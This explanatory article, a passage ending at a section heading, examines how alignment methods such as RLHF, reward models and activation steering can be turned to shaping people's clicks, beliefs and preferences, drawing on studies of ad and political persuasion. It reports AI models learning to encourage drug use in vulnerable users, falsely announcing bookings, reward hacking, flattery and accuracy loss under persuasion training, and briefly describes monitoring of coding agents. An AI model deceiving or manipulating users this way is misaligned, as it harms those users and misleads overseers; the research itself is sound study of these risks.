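# Alignment techniques used to monitor and shape human beliefs and preferences

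## Alignment methods and what it means to turn them on people

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model's behaviour match the goals of whoever trains or runs it. Developers need such methods because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text. This training teaches it to continue a passage but doesn't make it useful or safe to talk to. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large model at this stage supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Alignment techniques are a large part of how developers turn such a model into an assistant that answers the question and then stops.

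Alignment techniques work for whatever goals their user has. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call them "purpose-agnostic tools" and class them as dual-use, meaning that the same method can serve protective or harmful ends. They are concerned with governments and companies that give a model bad goals. But the techniques are also, more generally, ways of observing, predicting and changing behaviour, so they could be applied to people as well.

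### Four methods

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can follow a request. They show people different answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the human raters, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, best-of-k selection, uses the same reward model but leaves the weights unchanged. The system generates k candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score.

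Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it is running. Each layer of the model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: choosing a concept, computing a steering vector that points in its direction, and adding that vector to the activations at certain layers as the model writes. One way to find the vector is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. An activation h then becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength; a negative α weakens the concept. The weights don't change, so leaving out the addition restores the original model. Tan and colleagues (2024), as summarised in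 *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found that a vector that works on some inputs can fail on others or push the model in the wrong direction.

A persuasion evaluation tests an AI system by measuring how far it changes what people believe, intend or do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually ask participants how much they agree with a statement, have them read a text or talk with a model, and then ask again. They generally report the effect as the treated group's average minus the control group's, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. In one study that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, with 2,190 participants, a three-turn conversation with a model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

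Behavioural monitoring means checking what a model does once it is in use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system for monitoring AI agents that write software inside OpenAI. After an agent's session ends, a monitor built on another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agent's actions and internal reasoning. It looks for conduct that goes against what the user wanted or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

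### The loop they share

These methods are parts of a loop that consists of observing behaviour, building a predictor of it, choosing an intervention, measuring the result, and repeating. RLHF includes every step. The raters' choices are the observations, the reward model is the predictor, the change to the weights is the intervention, and new ratings measure its effect.

The other methods cover less of the loop. A monitor observes and predicts, and a reviewer decides whether to intervene. A persuasion evaluation only measures, unless somebody uses the score to choose the next version of the model. Steering mostly intervenes, though the steering vector can sometimes be used for measurement too. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used steering directions to build probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The researchers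 projected each prompt's activations onto a steering direction and trained a simple linear model on the resulting numbers to detect whether a concept was present. The probes were reliable with directions from the paper's own steering method but not with directions from a fine-tuning method called ReFT, so a direction that changes a behaviour is not necessarily good for detecting it.

The loop is powerful because its operator has to understand so little. Lambert explains that RLHF caught on for problems that are hard to specify, where people can pick the better of two answers without being able to state the rule behind the choice. The same would hold for influence over people. Someone who can measure a change of opinion and try enough messages may find an effective one without knowing why it works.

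### Three ways to aim the loop at people

A developer can optimise a model for its effect on people, as Meta did when it trained an ad-writing model on data about which adverts people clicked. The developer measures people's reactions and uses them to change the model. Developers can also do this unintentionally, because ordinary RLHF already uses a human reaction, the rater's approval. Bengio and colleagues warn that it may reward a model for manipulating its users.

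A developer can instead slant the answers that a model gives its users. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whose answers shifted towards Musk's political views. The shift apparently followed changes to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The developer can run the whole loop on the model, checking whether its answers come out as desired, without measuring any readers.

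Someone can also apply the method directly to a person, without needing a chatbot, to observe, predict and change the person instead of a model. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), for example, discusses how some neuroscientists use an artificial neural network as a proxy for a biological one when they design stimuli to activate particular neurons.

Evidence for one of these does not establish another. Proof that a company slanted its assistant does not show that any reader's opinion changed, and a trial in which a chatbot shifted average opinion does not show that anyone can steer a chosen individual. When researchers used steering vectors to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, they altered the chatbot's activations and affected users only through what it said. A company could also combine these cases by slanting an assistant and then training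 it on whether readers came to agree.

### What a developer has with a model and lacks with a person

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, written by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the ways in which that work is easier than studying brains. Anyone who applies an alignment method to a person loses these advantages.

Applying alignment methods to people first means losing direct access to the system's internals. A developer can read every weight in a network and record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, without recording noise or neuron fatigue. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of cells, and even a complete map of a brain's connections would not tell them how strong each connection is. A developer can also delete a neuron or hold it at a chosen value. The nearest equivalent in a brain is optogenetics, a laboratory technique that uses light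 to switch neurons on or off, but this is very far from adding or removing an opinion. Steering in the literal sense therefore has no counterpart for human beliefs.

Researchers can reset and copy a model but not a person, which changes what an experiment can establish. A developer can run two identical copies of a model, one with an intervention and one without, and the difference between them is the effect on that model. Both copies can then start again from the same state. A person remembers the first question when answering the second, and has no duplicate to serve as a control. Researchers therefore assign many people at random to treatment or control and compare the averages, which gives the average effect across the group. In the largest study in the table that Bengio and colleagues compiled, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI models moved views on policy issues by an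 average of 12 points. The average would be the same if everybody moved by 12 points or if a quarter of the participants moved by 48 and the rest did not move.

A model can also be given the same prompt a million times, whereas people get bored, become suspicious and leave. Their preferences also change over their lives, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites this as a reason not to treat preferences as a stable target. A large online service can partly compensate by running one trial on each of a hundred million users. But because those trials are on different people, they should help more with predicting how a population will respond than how any one member will.

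Someone who wants to shape a person's beliefs or preferences can still choose what that person sees and hears, and record what they then say, click or do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sorts methods for changing a model's behaviour by the access each one needs. Steering and related methods need the model's activations. RLHF needs at least the ability to fine-tune the model. Jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards, needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. A person never offers more than this last kind of access. Jailbreakers can do a good deal with that access, so the lack of weights and activations does not prove that methods for changing a model's behaviour cannot work on people.

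A predictive model of a person or population, which forecasts how they will answer, choose or respond, can indirectly restore some of the lost access. Because the model is ordinary software, its owner can copy it, reset it and test a million messages on it before sending one to a human being. However, the search may find a message that works only on the model, and only measurements on real people can settle whether it works on them. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* raises the same doubt about the brain experiments, where a stimulus may contain features that excite the artificial neurons but not the biological ones. RLHF has a similar problem, and Lambert and colleagues list over-optimisation against the reward model among its known difficulties.

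### What counts as repurposing

Ideas have moved from the study of people and animals into machine learning at least as much as in the other direction. Lambert and colleagues trace the term "reward" in machine learning to the study of animal behaviour and operant conditioning. The idea that we can infer what people value from what they choose comes from the economic theory of revealed preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define what a value is and use preferences as a stand-in.

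The debt is plainest in the equation at the centre of RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and psychologists had been modelling comparative judgments since the 1920s. Suppose a person sees two answers to a prompt s and prefers y_w to y_l. The model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability of that choice at

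$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,y_w) - r(s,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is how an economist would fit a model of human choice. The reward model is itself a model of human choice, but when the comparisons come from many raters, it need not describe any one of them. According to the survey, the meaning of the single score it produces then depends on how the developers sampled and combined the raters' judgments.

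So a firm that asks shoppers to compare two adverts and fits this equation to their answers has taken nothing from AI alignment. The same is true of a firm that runs an A/B test, showing randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page and keeping the more successful one. Web companies were running such tests and targeting adverts at individuals well before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published the paper on learning from human preferences that much of later RLHF builds on.

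A use should count as repurposing only if the alignment method adds something. The test is to compare the method with the best older tool that the same users could have chosen. The alignment method might change people's beliefs or preferences more, reach more people, cost less, or fit each person more closely. If it makes no difference of this kind, describing the use in alignment terms adds nothing. AI safety researchers already reason this way about other dangers. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already poses, and an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with and without the model.

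The baseline has to be chosen carefully, because it is easy to credit an alignment method with what AI does in general. In one experiment in the same table, static messages on policy issues moved readers by 9 points when a model wrote them and by 8 when people did. That experiment tested machine-written prose, not an alignment method. Isolating the method's effect requires comparing a model that has the extra training with the same model without it. Training on whether users were convinced passes this test, since studies cited by Bengio and colleagues found that it made models even more persuasive.

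Other uses qualify for different reasons, or only in some cases. Newspaper owners slanted the news long before chatbots, but changing a system prompt adds speed and reach because it alters every later conversation at once, at almost no cost. A government bent on censorship could simply ban a model, an objection Ball and Hackemann consider, but a ban is visible and deprives people of the whole tool, while a slanted assistant stays in daily use and is right about most things. Monitoring is harder to classify. Employers have long searched staff email for keywords, so a language model that reads the same email is a repurposed monitor only to the extent that it picks up what the keywords miss.

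A use can pass the test and still be acceptable. Persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject, and few people would object to a model that talks people out of a conspiracy theory this way. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgment, though researchers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Traditional propaganda can manipulate people without using any alignment technique.

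## Reward models trained on clicks, approval and belief change

Preference learning is the easiest of the four methods to use on people because the mathematics can stay the same. A developer only has to replace a rater's judgment of a text with a record of how the text affected a reader. Meta has done this with clicks on adverts, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities with changes in political opinion, and chatbot companies with their users' approval.

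### The training objective

The Bradley-Terry equation turns the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that one beats the other. To fit a reward model to a set of recorded comparisons, a developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,y_w) - r_\theta(s,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

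As before, σ converts the gap into a probability, s is the prompt, y_w the winning reply and y_l the losing one. If the reward model scores the two replies equally, the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. A one-point lead for the winner cuts that to 0.31, and a one-point lead for the loser raises it to 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change it. This means a score on its own doesn't measure how good a reply is.

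The developer then trains the language model against these scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_\theta(s,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible reply, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty for this difference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without it, training would push the language model towards whatever text scored highest, however strange.

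The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(s,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one reply scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At the lower value, small errors in the reward model cause large changes in what the language model writes.

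### Replacing the rater

These equations don't define what it means for one reply to beat another. In ordinary RLHF, it means that a person read both and picked one. When the label is an outcome, each reader usually sees only one text, so the comparison is between two groups of readers, and any difference between the groups can be mistaken for a difference between the texts. For example, an advert for ice cream can get more clicks in July than a better-written advert for boots, because readers are more likely to want ice cream in summer.

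Developers therefore look for pairs of texts that were published under similar conditions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singh and colleagues did this in 2024 with likes on Twitter. They extracted 1.57 million pairs from 180 million promotional tweets. In each pair, the same author had posted two similar messages close together in time, and one got far more likes than the other.

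Outcomes such as clicks also carry different information from raters' judgments of quality. A rater can mark a reply down for being misleading even if it would get the desired reaction, whereas a click on an advert counts in the text's favour whether the reader was interested or confused. A reward model trained on outcomes predicts how a population will react, so training a language model against it favours any text that gets the desired reaction, even if it does so by confusing readers.

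### Clicks on adverts

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run. The first version of the model, released in November 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to imitate rewritten adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained an improved version on clicks, a method the paper calls reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

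The labels came from an existing feature that let advertisers submit several human-written texts for the same advert. The team used its records to find pairs of adverts with the same image, title and target audience but different text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as the winner. This produced about 7 million pairs. The team also tried fitting a reward model directly to the click-through rates, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

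The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs held back from training, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from the labels. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the worse text will get at least as many clicks as the better one more than a third of the time by chance, so even a model that always picked the better text would often disagree with the labels.

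Meta then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on an objective with one extra term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_\theta(s,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\Big]$$

Here length(y) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the advert, and α sets the penalty for each one. The team added this penalty because the model tended to write too much. They also saw reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. The score kept rising while the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small round of human labelling to decide which version of the model to keep from training.

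For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta gave the resulting model, AdLlama, to a random half of 34,849 American advertisers and the imitation model to the rest. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Dividing total clicks by total views, without statistical adjustment, gives 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

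One group of advertisers used the imitation model, and the other used AdLlama, which is the same model with further training. The experiment therefore isolates what the alignment method added, as the test for repurposing requires. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of the words on readers, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations from about the same number of adverts. Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best, so having more variations may itself have raised the click rate.

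The training used only past adverts, so the feedback loop ran once. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of the model's own adverts back into training, which would let it discover styles that no advertiser had tried. They also suggest using the method for teaching materials, with test scores as the reward, and for public campaigns on vaccination or energy use.

### What a click shows about preferences

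A click shows that one person responded once to a text in a particular setting. Meta's researchers explain in a footnote that they use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are the true goal but too rare to give a clean signal.

Clicks are limited evidence of what people want. If the text that gets more clicks mentions free delivery, some of the extra clicks may come from people who already wanted the product and now think they can afford it. The text has then served their preference without changing it. Other clicks may come from people who had no interest until the wording made them curious, and who closed the page a moment later. Both kinds of click get the same label, so training can't favour the first over the second. Telling them apart would take other evidence, such as whether buyers kept the goods or came back.

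About 97% of views ended without a click under either model. A text that gets two more clicks per thousand views might bore or annoy many of the people who don't click, and a reward model that predicts only clicks would not measure that. AdLlama is good evidence that this kind of training can change what people do, by a small amount and on a very large scale. Meta didn't measure beliefs or lasting preferences, so AdLlama is not evidence that the training changed them.

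### Change of opinion as the label

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did measure beliefs in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science. This is the study with 76,977 participants in Bengio and colleagues' table. The 12-point effect quoted earlier matches the result for its most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 release of GPT-4o. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

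The study consisted of three survey experiments with British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each used the usual before-and-after design, with a model instructed to persuade the participant of a position. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and most chatted with a model about something neutral, such as dogs or office work.

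The first experiment supplied training data for the second and third. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations, cut each one off after its first turn, its second turn and so on, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To stop the model from memorising quirks of the data, they also had it predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the participant would rate the conversation. The persuasiveness label was a measured change of opinion, so nobody had to compare two replies.

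The researchers used this reward model for best-of-k selection, picking from 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment. They did not train the persuading model against it. As an alternative, they fine-tuned open models to imitate 9,270 unusually persuasive conversations. Some conditions combined the two methods.

| What the researchers added | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
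|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 3.04 | 51% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 2.12 | 28% |
| Reward model, both open models pooled | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models pooled | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Personalisation, all methods pooled | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.29 | 27% |

Imitation added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A plausible reason is that the team chose conversations in which participants had moved further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. Some of those people probably moved for reasons that had little to do with what the model wrote, so a model trained on their conversations would often be copying text that was not especially persuasive.

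No method of personalisation added more than a point. The researchers tried putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that contained such details, and giving the reward model the participant's age, gender, education and politics. Simply instructing the model to use facts and evidence gained about five times as much.

Some of the change lasted. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

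### Where the 51% comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues report in the abstract that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%", both in the preprint and in the manuscript that Science accepted. The figure matches the first row of the table, where the smallest model in the second experiment went from 5.93 points to 8.97, a ratio of 1.51. This is a relative gain for one model in one pairing of conditions. The absolute gain is 3 points on a 100-point scale, described in the preprint as a move from about 6 points to 9. When the same model had first gone through imitation training, the reward model added 2.35 points.

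The gain made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose every reply their small model sent. Anyone repeating this without a commercial provider would need an open reward model of similar quality and tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which may be harder to get than the computing power.

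The evidence is weaker for commercial models. The reward model made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points, p = 0.864) and a small one in the third (+0.80, p < 0.001). The 0.63 in the table is the weighted average of these two results. The developers had already trained these models themselves, and that training seems to matter more than the reward model did. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, which the researchers believe is the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. By comparison, the researchers estimate that ten times more computing power in initial training would add 1.59 points. So a company can make its model considerably more persuasive through general training, perhaps without intending to.

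### How much selection can gain

A short calculation shows why choosing among replies gives gains of this size. Suppose that the candidate replies at some point in a conversation differ in their true effect on the reader, with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. Suppose also that the reward model's predictions correlate with the true effects at ρ = 0.3. If both follow a normal distribution, sending the top-scoring reply instead of a random one gains on average

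$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 draws, so best-of-12 gains 0.3 × 2 × 1.63, or about 1 point. With 20 candidates the gain is 1.1 points. A perfect predictor would gain 3.3 points from the same 12 candidates.

The values of ρ and σ are invented, but under the formula, doubling the correlation to 0.6 gains as much as raising the number of candidates from 12 to about 1,000. An operator would therefore gain far more from spending money on better data about people than on more computing power to generate replies.

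The formula also fits the weak results for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between. More uniform replies mean a smaller σ in the formula, and if σ falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain from 12 candidates falls to a quarter of a point. The researchers expect better results from choosing among replies written under different instructions, because those replies would vary more.

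The calculation assumes that the predictor is as accurate about extreme replies as about ordinary ones. That assumption can fail under heavier optimisation, as Meta's repetitive adverts show. Best-of-12 optimises only mildly, since the original model might have written any reply it sends.

### Facts and falsehoods

The reward model made the open models more persuasive and less accurate. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every checkable claim from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate by this measure. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points and raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation.

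Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims drives persuasion. Across the eight persuasion strategies they gave the models, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims under the reward model would account for only about a third of a point of its 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have been selecting better claims, or replies that persuaded for some other reason.

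The false claims themselves do not seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims than when told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to give more evidence runs out of good evidence, and a reward model that predicts only opinion change does not screen out bad evidence.

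If so, a developer who cared about accuracy could reduce the loss. Imitation training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without affecting persuasion. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both treatments would be more persuasive than the untreated one and slightly more accurate. In the commercial models, the reward model caused no significant loss of accuracy, and the big losses had other causes. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's, and when told to argue with facts, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%.

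To estimate how persuasive someone could be by combining every advantage, the team selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and initially opposed participants by 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint). They contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. Persuasion is supposed to leave people able to inspect the reasons they are given, which nobody can do for 22 claims in a short chat.

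### Training the model itself to persuade

There is less evidence on training the language model's own weights on belief change. Dalmiere and colleagues tried this with 835 American participants. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused the instruction to be more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and applied Identity Preference Optimization, which adjusts the weights directly from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred text was the argument that had shifted its readers' ratings more.

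Participants read texts on ten political questions, each text adapted to the reader's personal profile. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy training alone. The preference stage added 0.03, which was not significant. In the larger study, by contrast, imitation failed and the reward model worked.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The smaller experiment's preference pairs were old arguments from an existing dataset, and its model got no feedback on its own writing, whereas the larger study's reward model scored new replies during live conversations. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.03 is around 0.2 either way, so the smaller experiment could have missed a modest benefit. GPT-4's texts also did no better than a neutral text, although a single message from GPT-4o moved readers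 by 6 points in the larger study, so the setup may have been poor at detecting persuasion of any kind.

Neither study tried full reinforcement learning on belief change, in which a model is trained over many rounds of talking to people and rewarded when they change their minds. The larger study's gains came from a single round of data collection and a fairly mild form of optimisation, so they are a poor guide to how large the gains could get.

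### Approval from users

Companies that run chatbots get another kind of label free, from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains on this feedback. They used other language models to simulate users, who talked to a safety-trained Llama model and rated its replies. After each round, the team trained the Llama model on the ratings and then ran another round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from ratings of single replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

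The researchers set up four situations in which a bad reply might please the user. In one, a user in a therapy-like chat wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use, and the booking assistant was announcing bookings it had not made. In the third situation, the assistant gave advice that left out the dangers of a risky choice, and in the fourth, it agreed with political views, however extreme.

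In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats. The team then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in their conversations while giving everyone else sound advice. The result held when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

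The solution to the training objective helps explain why being rare protects people so little. It gives the best reply for each prompt separately, and the prompt includes everything the user has revealed. The formula doesn't depend on how common such users are. Training has fewer examples of a rare type of user, so it may take longer to find the reply that exploits them, but that reply is still the optimum. (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization has a somewhat different objective, but the same reasoning should apply.) Paid raters are safer in this respect because the prompt normally contains nothing about the rater, so a model can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

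The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having another model filter out bad conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same on these tests as before training.

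How far these results apply to real chatbots depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but doesn't measure how common it is. They argue that a small minority of real people plausibly gives this kind of feedback, and that this is enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on the judgments of real evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

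Their result may be consistent with the political study, where knowing about the participant added only 0.43 points, because that figure is an average over everyone. If personalisation had moved 2% of participants by 21 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would have been about the same. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect as a sign that people respond to political arguments in similar ways, which is reasonable for arguments about tax or transport. The small effect is less reassuring about a lonely person who depends on a chatbot, and about harms that affect few people.

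OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that a model with this kind of fault can pass its developer's tests.

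In 2023 Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, described a reward model that scored replies by how likely they were to keep a user talking. The app then applied best-of-k selection, as the political study later did, but it selected for engagement rather than belief. Time spent talking is an even more ambiguous label than a click, since a person may keep talking because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

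### Agreement as the label

Reward models can also help people find common ground. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, drafts statements for groups who disagree about a political question. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model turns the opinions into several candidate statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

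The reward model here predicts whether people will endorse a statement. Members know they are judging a proposal and can reject it, so a draft succeeds if they find it acceptable, whereas a reply in the political study succeeded if it changed what people thought. But if people endorse vague statements more readily than precise ones, the model will favour vague ones, and a group may agree on a wording while still disagreeing about what to do.

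## Steering vectors in models that talk to people

With activation steering, a developer can make a chatbot warmer, colder or more flattering by adding a vector to its activations while it writes, and can choose how much of the vector to add. Unlike training on clicks or changes of opinion, this doesn't require a large record of how people reacted. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute gave thousands of people chatbots steered to different levels of friendliness and followed many of them for a month. Their trials are the most direct evidence of how a steered model affects the people who talk to it.

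### Finding the vector

The simplest way to find a steering vector is the subtraction described earlier, here the average activation over replies that show a trait minus the average over replies that don't. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) did this in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, using 40 questions for each trait and a second model to score the answers. In one of their models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and so is the steering vector v. Steering replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with h + λv, where λ is the strength. A negative λ pushes the model towards the opposite trait.

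Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the Oxford and AI Security Institute study, trained the vector instead of subtracting averages. They started with pairs of replies to the same message, a relationship-seeking one (y₊) and a relationship-avoiding one (y₋), and searched for the v that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid h+dv)}{\pi(y_+\mid h)}\;-\;d\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid h+dv)}{\pi(y_-\mid h)}\right)\right]$$

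Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, d is +1 or −1 at random, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. This is the reward-model loss with each reply's score replaced by how much the vector changes the reply's log-probability. It trains a single vector to favour the warm reply when added (d = +1) and the cold reply when subtracted (d = −1). Language models wrote and graded the 15,896 training examples, so training used no human reactions.

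The steering strength λ has no natural unit. In Kirk and colleagues' study, λ = 1 means one copy of their trained vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scaled its vectors to length one and needed a coefficient of 2,000 for one model family and 200 for another. A strength that works on one model is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for another.

Too much steering makes any model incoherent, because it pushes the activations away from the values the later layers normally receive. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), at least 88% of replies were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4. Adding several traits at once makes the problem worse. Chia and colleagues, who wanted to do this with harmful traits, recorded activations on 500 prompts, found the main directions in which these varied, and kept only the part of each vector that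 lay along those directions.

### Why use a vector instead of a prompt

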